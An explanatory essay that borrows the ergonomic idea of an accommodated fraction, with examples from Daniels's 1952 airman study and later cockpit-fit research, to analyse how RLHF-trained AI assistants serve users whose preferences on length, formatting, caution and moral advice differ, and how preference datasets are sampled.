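# Designing one AI model's behaviour for many people with the methods of ergonomic accommodation

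## What it means for one design to fit a population

Ergonomics is the study of how to fit tools, workplaces and equipment to the people who use them. Since the 1950s its practitioners have worked on designing one cockpit, chair or garment for a population of bodies that differ in many ways at once. Developers of AI assistants now face a similar problem with behaviour. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model that follows a policy, a rule that turns an input into a response. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). These users differ in how long they want an answer to be, from two sentences to two pages, and in whether they want every risk spelled out or find warnings a nuisance. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague's mistake may want a straight recommendation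 or only the considerations.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fits a statistical model of users' tastes to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. By its estimates, a user with average tastes picks the longer of two otherwise identical answers 60% of the time when their lengths differ by one standard deviation, but 9% of users prefer the shorter one. Users are more evenly divided on formatting, as 42% would rather have an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji.

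Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found the same split over length in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated answers from 21 models. A rule-based search of written comments found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. The search missed most of the indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. On caution, participants rated the importance of safe answers at 80 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. They agreed more about the importance of factual answers, for which the standard deviation was 16.

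Moral advice is harder, because there is no agreed answer for a model to get right. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and, when asking for advice, told the model which way the user leaned. On public policy, some models went along with the user almost every time, some steered towards a side of their own, and some took no side. Developers have in effect chosen incompatible ways of handling contested questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's and finds that they match where people mostly agree, but that the models don't reproduce the spread of opinion where people are divided.

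### Doorways, seats and answers

In ergonomics, a design accommodates a person when it meets every stated requirement for that person at once. The accommodated fraction is the share of the target population for whom this holds, and the target population is the set of people the designer means to serve, stated before the design exists. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2004), in *Guidelines for Using Anthropometric Data in Product Design*, puts the traditional requirements as reach, clearance and strength: the smallest person can reach the control, the largest can get through the opening, the weakest can work the lever. (Linguists use "accommodation" for something else, the way speakers drift towards each other's manner of talking, and *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) takes the word in that sense.)

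Designers describe bodies in percentiles. A percentile is the value of a measurement that a given percentage of people fall below, so 5% of people have legs shorter than the 5th percentile of leg length. *Anthropometry & Biomechanics*, a terminology standard from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), gives the customary design range as the 5th-percentile woman to the 95th-percentile man. On a single measurement, that range leaves out the smallest 5% of women and the largest 5% of men, or 5% of everybody. A percentile applies to one measurement, not to a whole person, a point that Gilbert Daniels's study of American airmen made famous.

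A doorway is the easy case because its height is a one-sided dimension, meaning that designing for the tallest people harms nobody else. The standard height is 80 inches. IISE estimates that another 20 inches would let the tallest people alive walk through, but builders stop at 80 because of cost. If F(h) is the proportion of people whose height in shoes is at most h, then a doorway of height h accommodates a share F(h) of people, and this share never falls as h increases.

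The seat height of a kitchen chair is a two-sided dimension, which means that adjusting it to suit one person can make it worse for another. HFES gives a typical seat height of 460 mm, and lower-leg lengths of 351 mm at the 5th percentile and 476 mm at the 95th. Even in shoes that add 25 mm, the short-legged person's feet hang 84 mm above the floor. Lowering the seat would help that person but push the long-legged person's knees up. If a seat of height h suits anyone whose leg length is within a tolerance t of h, the fraction of people accommodated is F(h + t) − F(h − t), where F is the cumulative distribution of leg lengths. For a typical bell-shaped population, this fraction rises to a peak and then falls as h increases. The best height is at the peak, but unless t is large, that height still leaves out some people with shorter legs and some with longer legs.

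The chair's 460 mm seat height is near the top of the range of leg lengths. HFES defends it as a reasonable compromise because people with short legs can add a footrest, while people with long legs have no similar remedy. How much misfit is tolerable also depends on how the chair is used, since a poor fit does little harm over a meal but a good deal over a working day at a computer.

Answer length is like the seat. It is a preference dimension, a direction along which people differ in which responses they prefer, and lengthening answers to suit the majority, who want more, makes them worse for the 9% who want less. The two details of the chair plausibly carry over, though nobody seems to have tested this inference. A reader can skim a long answer more easily than recover what a short one left out, which would be a reason to err on the long side, unless the assistant is reading aloud. And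 an extra paragraph is a small nuisance in a single exchange but a larger one for somebody who consults the assistant forty times a day.

A doorway tall enough for the tallest users also lets everyone shorter through, as a matter of geometry. Researchers have to check whether a preference works the same way, even a preference for factual accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues assumed in their main model that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When they removed that assumption, the model fitted the data just as well, with 10% of users mildly preferring the less accurate answer. Mistakes by the AI judge that scored accuracy may account for some of this apparent preference.

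### From comparisons to a policy

Developers train a language model's policy instead of writing it out. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form.

The developer starts with a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. The developer collects many of these comparisons.

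Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The scores have to predict the choices. Under the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 0.4 predicts about 60 to 40, and a gap of 1 predicts 73 to 27. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

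Finally, the developer trains the policy against the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. In the idealised case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses.

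A higher β makes the trained policy favour the majority's preference more strongly. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a long answer and 40% a short one, and that the starting model gives each half the time. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the long answer 60% of the time. With β at 5, it gives the long answer 88% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the short answer get it only about 12% of the time.

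Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response but doesn't identify the annotator, so two annotators who want different things look the same as one who is inconsistent. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes this as "akin to postulating a single user" with the population's average preferences. Those preferences may match those of few real users. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated users choosing among ten models, the model with the highest average appeal was the wrong choice for 53% of the users.

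The standard method of model training also never requires anyone to name the target population, a step that HFES calls critical and often overlooked in product design. The annotators stand in for that population by default.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve or represent people whose values and preferences differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats these definitions, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use them to organise a survey of 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their running example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

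An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour the status quo, the model gives those answers in the same proportions over many tries.

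Wu and Bodhwani's table classifying methods and evaluations has 38 entries, of which 18 concern the distributional form of pluralism, 16 the steerable form and 4 the Overton form. They also ask whose preferences count, and they treat a claim of pluralism as incomplete unless it specifies a population, a country or a subgroup. They arrived independently at the ergonomist's requirement that a design have a defined target population.

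None of the three forms is the same as accommodation, and the distributional form can be far from it. Suppose each resident wants to hear their own view. A model that matches the 50/30/20 split gives a random resident their own view with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, while a model that always recommends broad expansion does so 50% of the time. The first model is like a shop that stocks shoes in the right proportions but hands them out at random. Sorensen and colleagues propose the distributional form mainly for simulating or surveying populations, where this objection doesn't apply, and they themselves ask whose views the target distribution would represent for a general assistant like ChatGPT.

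An Overton answer includes everyone's view, but it is too long for the person who wanted two sentences, and accommodation requires satisfying both the wish to be represented and the wish for brevity. Sorensen and colleagues add that a badly drawn window of views produces false balance. Steerability comes closest to a method ergonomists use, the adjustable seat. Someone still has to decide how far users can steer the model, since a developer may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones.

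### The proposed correspondence

| Ergonomics | Language models | Where the likeness is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Preferences | A tape measure reads a leg directly. Researchers infer preferences from choices, which change with the question. |
| Workspace | Policy | A fixed seat has one height. A policy can give short answers to some prompts and long answers to others. |
| Fit | Acceptable response | Feet reach the floor or they do not. People dispute what acceptable moral advice is. |
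| Adjustable seat | Steerable model | A sitter can feel when the height is right. A user may not know which features of an answer they reward. |

This proposal needs testing, and almost no published work connects ergonomic accommodation with AI behaviour. Sabien (2016), in *Lt. Gilbert S. Daniels and the myth of averages*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, retells the story of the airmen as a lesson against one-size-fits-all strategies but doesn't use the ergonomic method. Marazita, Parkinson and Menold, in *Leveraging AI and Multivariate Analysis to Convert Product Requirements into Product Specifications*, instead use AI to help designers size physical products. On the ergonomic side, the closest link is a remark in BSI's *multivariate analysis using anthropometric data and a virtual fit tool*, a standard on designing for many body measurements together, that its approach can also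 include user preferences unrelated to body size. On the AI side, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". An ergonomist could ask the same about a chair, but LaCroix reaches the question through economics and concludes that the answer lies more with institutions than with engineering.

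The first row of the table matters most, because a design can fit a person's preferences only if they are stable. The evidence on this is mixed. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a system given both the prompt and the user's tastes could choose responses that beat the best single model's 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system given only the prompt. But they assume that tastes are fixed and treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the differences they attribute to people may be changes in one person's mood. Chen and colleagues followed the same participants across several conversations and found stable differences between them, above all in how much length mattered to them. Yet information about the individual improved their predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. One measurement is enough for the length of a leg, but they had a median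 of six conversations per person, which is probably too few to establish what someone prefers.

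## Why fitting each dimension separately leaves many people out

On a single measurement, a design range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves out one person in ten. But a pilot has to fit a cockpit in many ways at once, with eyes above the instrument panel, head below the canopy, feet on the pedals and a hand on the throttle. The pilots whose torsos are too long are mostly different people from those whose arms are too short, so each added requirement excludes some people who met all the others. In 1952 and again in 1972, American military researchers counted the people excluded this way and found far more than the usual design rules implied.

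### The search for an average airman

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for an average man among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. From the more than 130 measurements the Air Force had taken of each man in a 1950 survey, he chose ten that matter for clothing. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits rounded to whole centimetres. For height, the range was 174 to 178 cm. Such a range usually includes the middle 25 to 30% of men, and Daniels considered it liberal because on most measurements it spans at least a full clothing size.

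He then went through the ten measurements in order, removing the men outside the band each time. The last column of the table gives the number who would have remained if the measurements were independent. It comes from multiplying the shares of men who were average on each one.

| Measurement | Average on this one alone | Average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
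| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are somewhat correlated, which is why 28 men were left after five cuts, rather than the six expected if the measurements were unrelated. But the correlation is too weak for anyone to have been left after all ten. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of the two men left after the ninth cut. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below it and 9 above. Daniels added that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result, though he didn't show the figures.

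In *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design 70 Years* (2022), Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise on two modern databases. They widened the band to 0.35 standard deviations because 0.3 included only 20 to 25% of people on each measurement. Three of 6,068 American military personnel, about one in 2,000, passed all ten cuts and so counted as average. None of the 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe did, though one passed the first nine.

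The three people left in the military sample were all men. The researchers had computed one average for both sexes from a sample that was two-thirds male, and the last women were eliminated after the sixth measurement. An average over two groups of unequal size is closer to the larger group's average, so members of the smaller group are less likely to match it.

### The crashes and the adjustable seats

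Most people who know of Daniels's work know it from a more dramatic story. Rose's *When U.S. air force discovered the flaw of averages*, a book extract published in the Toronto Star, opens with air force pilots unable to keep control of their planes and 17 of them crashing in a single day. Sabien, retelling the story for AI researchers, writes that no pilot was within 15% of the average on the ten dimensions and that this discovery led to adjustable seats. Pettys-Baker and colleagues also describe the crashes, citing Rose.

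Daniels's note mentions neither crashes nor adjustable seats. Its worked examples are a doorway and a set of clothes, and the organisers of the 1950 survey said they needed new data mainly for skin-tight flying suits. The 15% figure is also wrong. Nearly every man in the Air Force was within 15% of the average height (149 to 202 cm), whereas Daniels's band extended only about 1% either side of the average. The figure may be a garbled version of "the middle 30%".

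The military knew a decade earlier that poorly fitting cockpits were a problem. *Statistical Concepts in Design* (McConville and Churchill, 1976) recounts that for a time before the Second World War the US limited fighter pilots to 68 inches in height. Wartime demand for aircrew ended the size limits, but the aircraft in service had been built around them. Military anthropologists responded with jointed drafting-board figures in small, average and large sizes for designers to try in their drawings. Randall and colleagues' 1946 account of that work already discusses fighter seats that moved up and down on slide tubes.

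The note is therefore evidence of how rarely people are average, but not of what happens to pilots in a cockpit built for the average. It is also weak evidence of how many people a design can serve, since few designs fit only people within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean.

### Thirteen cockpit measurements

Rose writes that the Air Force soon demanded cockpits that would fit pilots between the 5th and 95th percentiles on each dimension, and presents this as the solution. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population as the Result of Imposed Multivariate Anthropometric Limits*, tested the effect of such a rule. They used data on 1,547 men from a 1964 survey of naval aviation personnel, after excluding two with missing data. They selected 13 of the 96 measurements that matter in a cockpit, including sitting height, eye height, reach, shoulder width and several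 leg and arm lengths.

Designers had assumed that limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles would exclude 10% of users. In the data, these limits excluded 814 men, or 52.6%. The Navy's stricter rule for cockpits used the 3rd and 98th percentiles and should have excluded 5%. It excluded 499 men, or 32.3%.

Each cut removes more new people when its measurement is weakly correlated with those already used. The first cut, on sitting height, removed 152 men. The next, on eye height, removed only 57 more, because eye height has a correlation of 0.93 with sitting height and the first cut had already removed most men with an extreme eye height. Reach has a correlation of only 0.38 with sitting height, and it removed another 110. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 measurements, only 11 had a correlation above 0.70.

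Of the 814 excluded men, 355 were outside the limits on just one measurement and another 168 on two. Only 60 were outside on six or more. A typical excluded aviator was within the limits on eleven or twelve measurements and had, say, unusually broad shoulders, rather than being very large or very small overall.

Military specifications contained the same mistake. *The Effects of Multiple Anthropometric Constraints on the Accommodation of Personnel* (Bartholomew, 1980) quotes a US standard that required designs to accommodate at least 90% of users. The standard's next sentence told designers to use the 5th and 95th percentiles of each critical dimension. A design with more than one critical dimension can follow that instruction and still accommodate fewer than 90% of users.

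These exclusions come from applying a rule, and a real cockpit may be roomier than its specification. Bartholomew compared the Navy's aircraft with a 1975 sample of personnel, using the limits the Navy had measured in each cockpit, and found that every aircraft accommodated more than 90% of the sample. However, those limits covered only four dimensions, and Bartholomew found inconsistencies in the data that he couldn't explain.

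### The arithmetic of joint coverage

When measurements are unrelated, the shares of people who fit on each one multiply, so n ranges that each cover 90% of people together cover 0.9ⁿ. When measurements are perfectly correlated, the same people fall outside every range and the share stays at 90%. Real body measurements fall between these two cases. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reproduces another example, from Air Force researcher Gregory Zehner and colleagues, in which the share accommodated fell from 90% to 82%, 78%, 71% and finally 67% as they added four more dimensions.

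| Data | Range on each dimension | If unrelated | Measured | If perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zehner's 5 dimensions | 5th–95th | 59% | 67% | 90% |
| Moroney and Smith's 13 | 5th–95th | 25% | 47% | 90% |
| Moroney and Smith's 13 | 3rd–98th | 51% | 68% | 95% |

If each of 13 limits excludes about 10% of 1,547 men, there are roughly 2,000 misfits, counting a man once for each limit he falls outside. Correlations between the measurements affect how many men these misfits are spread across, but not the total. If the measurements were perfectly correlated, about 155 men would have 13 misfits each. In Moroney and Smith's data, 814 men had an average of 2.4 each.

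To accommodate 90% of people on ten unrelated dimensions at once, the range for each dimension must cover 0.9 to the power of one tenth, or 98.95% of people. On a bell-shaped distribution, a range that covers 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. Covering 98.95% takes about 2.56, which makes every range 56% wider. With the standard deviation of 6.2 cm that Daniels reported for height, the range grows from 20 cm to 32 cm. McConville and Churchill report that among airmen surveyed in 1967, the middle half differed in height by 8.4 cm, the middle 90% by about 20 cm, and the whole sample by about 36 cm. Accommodating 90% of people on all ten dimensions therefore requires each range to cover nearly everyone.

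Correlations between dimensions allow somewhat narrower ranges, but a designer who doesn't know them loses little by ignoring them. If each of ten ranges misses 1% of people, together they miss at most 10%, whatever the correlations. To guarantee this, each range must extend 2.58 standard deviations either side of the mean, barely more than the 2.56 needed for unrelated dimensions.

Moroney and Smith published tables for finding the joint coverage of two measurements from their correlation. For more than two, they thought the only alternative to test-fitting every user might be a computer model of bodies in cockpits. Later researchers reduced the number of dimensions first, with methods such as principal component analysis.

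The same arithmetic should apply to an assistant with fixed habits, although nobody seems to have measured it. Suppose that its answer length, formatting, caution, directness and warmth each suit 90% of users. The share of users suited by all five could be as low as 50%, if no user has more than one complaint, or as high as 90%, if the same users have all the complaints. If the complaints were unrelated, it would be 59%. A developer who surveys satisfaction with each habit separately can't tell which of these is true. To find out, the developer would need to ask the same people about all five habits and count those who are satisfied with every one.

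The inference is weakest in assuming that every misfit is disqualifying. A pilot who cannot reach the throttle cannot fly, but a reader who dislikes emoji may tolerate them to get a good answer. Adding a requirement can lower the accommodated fraction but never raise it, so a long list of small annoyances would make any assistant look like a failure. For the same reason, two accommodated fractions are comparable only if they are based on the same list of requirements.

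### Why percentiles do not add up

Hardly anyone is at the 5th percentile on every dimension, yet designers often try to handle many dimensions by imagining such a "5th-percentile person". *Prediction of Anthropometric Accommodation in Aircraft Cockpits* (Zehner, 2001) reports that in the 1967 Air Force survey, only 1.3% of men were below the 5th percentile in both height and weight, while 9% were below it in one or the other.

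The idea also fails because percentiles other than the 50th do not add up, as Robinette and McConville (1981) showed in *An Alternative to Percentile Models*. They divided height into seven body segments and summed the 5th percentile of each. The total was 156 mm less than the 5th percentile of height itself, a bigger gap than the average height difference between men and women in the US Army. McConville and Churchill had earlier summed the 95th percentiles of 14 segments measured on 1,905 Air Force women. The total was 202 cm, 19 cm more than the height of the tallest woman in the sample.

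The reason is that someone with short shins usually has some other segment that is less short, so a whole body varies less than its parts would suggest. Suppose that two segments each have a standard deviation of 3 cm. The standard deviation of their sum is

√(3² + 3² + 2 × r × 3 × 3),

where r is the correlation between them. If r is 1, the result is 6 cm and the percentiles add up exactly. If r is 0, it is only 4.2 cm. On bell-shaped distributions, the 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the true 5th percentile of the sum is 7.0 cm below its mean. Adding the two separate 5th percentiles gives a figure 9.9 cm below, which is too small by almost 3 cm. Each further segment makes the error larger. The 50th percentile escapes because on symmetric distributions it equals the mean, and means always add.

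The mistake persists in current standards. *Important: Do not simply combine percentiles!*, a notice from KAN, a German standards commission, points to an international standard for earth-moving machinery that lists a "small operator" with 5th-percentile values for every dimension. Short operators often have stomachs deeper than the median, so a cab built for the listed figure could be too tight for them.

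Robinette and McConville proposed regression as an alternative. The designer fixes one or two main measurements, such as height and weight, and predicts the rest from them. The predicted measurements do add up to a possible body. But as Zehner points out, each prediction is the average for people of that height and weight, so it leaves out the variation among them. A man at the 95th percentile in both height and weight has a predicted head length at only the 66th percentile, and a helmet built to that figure would be too small for many men of his size.

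AI developers could make the same mistake with invented users. A tester might combine the shortest answers anyone wants with the strictest caution and the plainest formatting, and call the result an extreme user. If those tastes are only loosely related, people with all three are far rarer than people with any one of them, and may not exist. Filling in a persona's other tastes from age or country would have the same weakness as regression, because every member of a group would get the group's average tastes.

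### When the average is the best single design

Daniels measured how many people are near the average on every dimension, not whether some other fixed design would serve more people. Many people confuse these two questions when they conclude from his result that a design for the average fits nobody. A theorem from 1955 can be used to answer the second question for a large class of populations.

The theorem appears in Anderson (1955), *The integral of a symmetric unimodal function over a symmetric convex set*, and Sherman (1955), in *A Theorem on Convex Sets with Applications*, restates it in full. In the language of design, let each person have an ideal point x, measured from the population mean, and let f(x) be the density of people at that point. A design at point d serves everyone whose ideal point is within a tolerance region E around d. The accommodated fraction is then

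A(d) = ∫ f(x + d) dx, taken over E.

The theorem has two conditions. The population must be symmetric about its mean and single-peaked, in the sense that the points where the density exceeds any given level form a convex set. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The tolerance region must also be symmetric and convex. If both conditions hold, then

A(kd) ≥ A(d) for every k between 0 and 1.

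In other words, moving a design straight towards the mean never reduces the number of people it serves, so no fixed design can serve more people than the mean does. The normal distribution satisfies the first condition in any number of dimensions, whether or not the dimensions are correlated.

The number of people a design at the mean serves depends on the tolerance. With ten unrelated, normally distributed dimensions and Daniels's tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations, it serves about one person in 1.9 million, and any other design serves even fewer. With a tolerance of 2 standard deviations, it serves 63%. Moving the design by one standard deviation on a single dimension lowers this to 55%, and doing so on all ten lowers it to 17%. The slogan about designing for the average therefore holds at the narrower tolerance but not at the wider one.

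This changes how to read Fradkin and colleagues' finding that the model with the highest average appeal was the wrong choice for most simulated users. Each of those users would prefer another model, but they don't agree on which. If their tastes form a single symmetric cluster, a developer who can offer only one fixed behaviour should still aim at the middle, because aiming elsewhere would serve fewer people. To serve more people, the developer would have to widen what users will tolerate or let the behaviour adjust.

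The conditions fail in ordinary cases. On a one-sided dimension such as doorway height, the tolerance region isn't symmetric. Daniels's example of bad design was a doorway only as high as the average man is tall, which would make about half of men stoop. The other condition fails when the population is skewed. If most users want short answers and a few want very long ones, those few pull the mean above the lengths most people want.

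### Two camps

A design set at the average works worst when users split into two distant groups. Suppose half of users have an ideal point at −2, half have one at +2, and each user accepts anything within 1 of their own. The mean is 0, which is 2 away from every user's ideal point, so a design there serves no one. A design at −2 or +2 serves half of users, and no fixed design can serve more, because none is within 1 of both points.

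HFES gives a similar example in three dimensions. A designer needs one box for three objects that measure 2 × 3 × 1, 1 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 1 × 2. The box can be up to one unit larger than an object in any direction, but no smaller. The average box, 2 × 2 × 2, holds none of them, and a 3 × 3 × 3 box is too loose for each object in one direction. A box built for one of the objects fits at least that object.

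When users split into two camps, a design at the mean can still serve most of them if their tolerance is wide enough. If the users at −2 and +2 accepted anything within 2 of their ideal, the mean would serve all of them. Tolerance also matters when ideals vary within each camp. Suppose each camp follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a tolerance of 1, a design at the mean serves 16% of users and a design at either camp's centre serves 34%. With a tolerance of 3, the mean serves 84% and a camp's centre 58%. A developer therefore needs to know both how far apart users' ideals are and how much deviation users will accept.

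Whether a model tuned to "average preferences" ends up in the gap between camps depends on what the developer averages. If users' dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from the ideal, the average dissatisfaction in the first example is

½(d + 2)² + ½(d − 2)² = d² + 4,

which is lowest at d = 0, the point that serves nobody. If each user is simply either served or not, then averaging over users favours one of the camps instead. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons need not match either calculation.

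When giving moral advice, an assistant that hints at a recommendation but never states it is halfway between users who want a straight answer and users who want only the considerations. It may frustrate both groups, or it may be acceptable to both if neither minds much. If it isn't acceptable to both, the developer does better to design for one group than to compromise, but then knowingly leaves the other out.

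A developer can't tell from the share of users on each side whether they are polarised or mostly indifferent. The near-even split over emoji that Fradkin and colleagues found could come from two similar-sized groups with strong opposing preferences, or from a single cluster of users who hardly care, with slightly more than half leaning in favour. A moderate number of emoji could be the worst choice in the first case and the best in the second.

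## Deciding whom to serve and what counts as being served

Before designers can calculate an accommodated fraction, they have to decide which people to count and what each of them must be able to do. Either decision can make a poor design look good. For example, an air force can truthfully report that its aircraft fit nearly all its pilots if it admits only recruits who fit them.

### People who could become pilots

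In 1993, the US defense secretary called on the services to open more careers to women. Air Force aircraft were designed for male pilots at least 64 inches tall, with a sitting height of at least 34 inches, and only about 45% of military women met those limits. Zehner explains that cockpit designers had traditionally based their design limits on measurements of pilots already in service. A new cockpit designed this way suits the kind of people who were allowed to fly the old ones.

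Zehner instead wanted a sample of people who could become pilots if the size limits were removed. The Air Force's own surveys were unsuitable because it had last measured male pilots in 1967 and women in 1968, and most of those women were medical workers. He used a 1988 Army survey with over 200 measurements of each of more than 5,000 soldiers. The Army had measured extra people from some racial and age groups so that researchers could later assemble samples in whatever proportions they needed.

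He then considered how pilots differ from soldiers. Pilots need a college degree, so he considered dropping soldiers under 21, but he kept them because limb and torso lengths hardly differed with age. He removed soldiers outside the Air Force's weight limits. He used the racial mix of American college graduates, who were then about 85% white, and also analysed each ethnic group separately because the mixed sample mostly reflected its largest group.

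Asking for volunteers would not have solved the problem. In 2008 and 2011, Air Force researchers measured 700 aircrew volunteers, only 60 of them women. Officers made up 93% of the male volunteers, but only 69% of male aircrew in 2013. In *A Statistical Matching Procedure To Increase Diversity*, Mullenger and Zehner replaced the 60 women with 913 from Army and Marine surveys, chosen to match female aircrew in height, weight and background. They also had waist measurements from fitness tests, but dropped them after a comparison suggested that people had been sucking in their stomachs.

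The 913 women represent women who already fly, not those excluded by the size limits. In 2023 the Navy began its first aircrew survey since 1964. According to Defense One's *Navy, Marines Measuring Thousands of Aircrew to Improve Fit*, the researchers planned to measure 4,400 people and also wanted to measure people whose size bars them from training. Future equipment would then have to fit those people too.

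### The people behind preference data

Developers of language models mostly start from the people who give them feedback, and outsiders often can't find out who those people are. OpenAI had published no preference data for its GPT models when *Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveyed developers' practices. Public datasets show what such groups can look like, but not whose feedback any particular company uses.

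*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset that Chen and colleagues later searched for stable differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, the newest of the three. All three teams paid their participants.

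| | PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | HUMAINE, by Petrova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in 5 countries | 23,404, in the US and UK |
| Feedback | 8,011 rated conversations | 233,319 comparisons | 119,890 judgments |
| Intended to resemble | The public in the US and UK, and a spread of regions elsewhere | Users of generative AI in each country | The public in the US and UK |
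| Known gaps | Nobody without English; mostly white, Western and educated | Nobody without English; few people over 55 or with little schooling | No other countries; no correction for sex, education or income |

Zhang and colleagues gave a recruiting firm targets for age, sex, education and ethnicity, but they report that the people who completed the work differed a good deal from those targets. Men made up 69% of the Indian sample. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Every annotator had to know some English because the instructions were in English, although two thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. The researchers extracted a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative. The prompts they wrote in advance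 also avoided politics, health and human rights, although annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

The choice of participants can change which model is selected. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly let a small group of PRISM's American participants pick the model they rated highest on average, then checked how well that model suited others. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a worse model, and groups of men tended to pick models that suited other people less. A hundred white participants chose better for the population as a whole than a hundred people drawn from the full sample, but worse for non-white participants, so a good average result doesn't prove that the sample was good.

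Weighting can correct for some gaps. Petrova and colleagues estimate how preferences vary with age, ethnicity and politics, then weight the results by each group's share in the census. Suppose an assistant suits 80% of people under 55 and 50% of older people. In a sample where one person in ten is over 55, the accommodated fraction is 77%. In a population where four in ten are, it is 68%. Age deserves this care, because in HUMAINE a model's rank changed about twice as much between age groups as between ethnic or political groups. But the correction assumes that people over 55 who take paid studies online want the same things as people over 55 who don't. (All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such participants.)

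Substituting one sample for another is safer with bodies than with preferences, because two women of the same height and weight usually have legs of similar length, while two people of the same age and nationality may want very different answers. *PLURAL* (2026) attempts such a substitution on a large scale. It uses a survey of values with nationally representative samples in 92 countries to generate about 500,000 artificial preference examples for 20 of those countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on these examples represented their national values better.

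This approach can cover people who would never sign up to rate chatbots, but the people in the survey weren't judging AI answers. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose among AI answers to everyday prompts. Countries differ mainly along two dimensions in surveys of values, but those dimensions explained little of the difference between countries in the answers people chose. Within each country, people differed widely on both dimensions.

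### Raters, users and people who stay away

Even a perfectly balanced panel of paid raters may behave differently from users. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, points out that many crowdworkers are experienced AI annotators with a financial reason to pay attention. They may read more carefully than a student revising for an exam.

Arena's voters are closer to real users because they volunteer and ask their own questions, but they are self-selected. Kirk and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models ranked considerably lower among PRISM's participants than among Arena's voters. This may be because the two groups differ or because they discussed different topics. PRISM asked people to talk about values and controversies, while Arena's users ask more about code and other tasks.

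People whom an assistant has put off don't appear in its usage records. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match existing users of generative AI, and so risked the same circularity as the designers who measured serving pilots. If older people stay away because assistants suit them badly, a sample modelled on current users will contain few older people, and the assistants will seem to suit nearly everyone. A survey of the general public avoids this if it includes people who have tried an assistant and given up.

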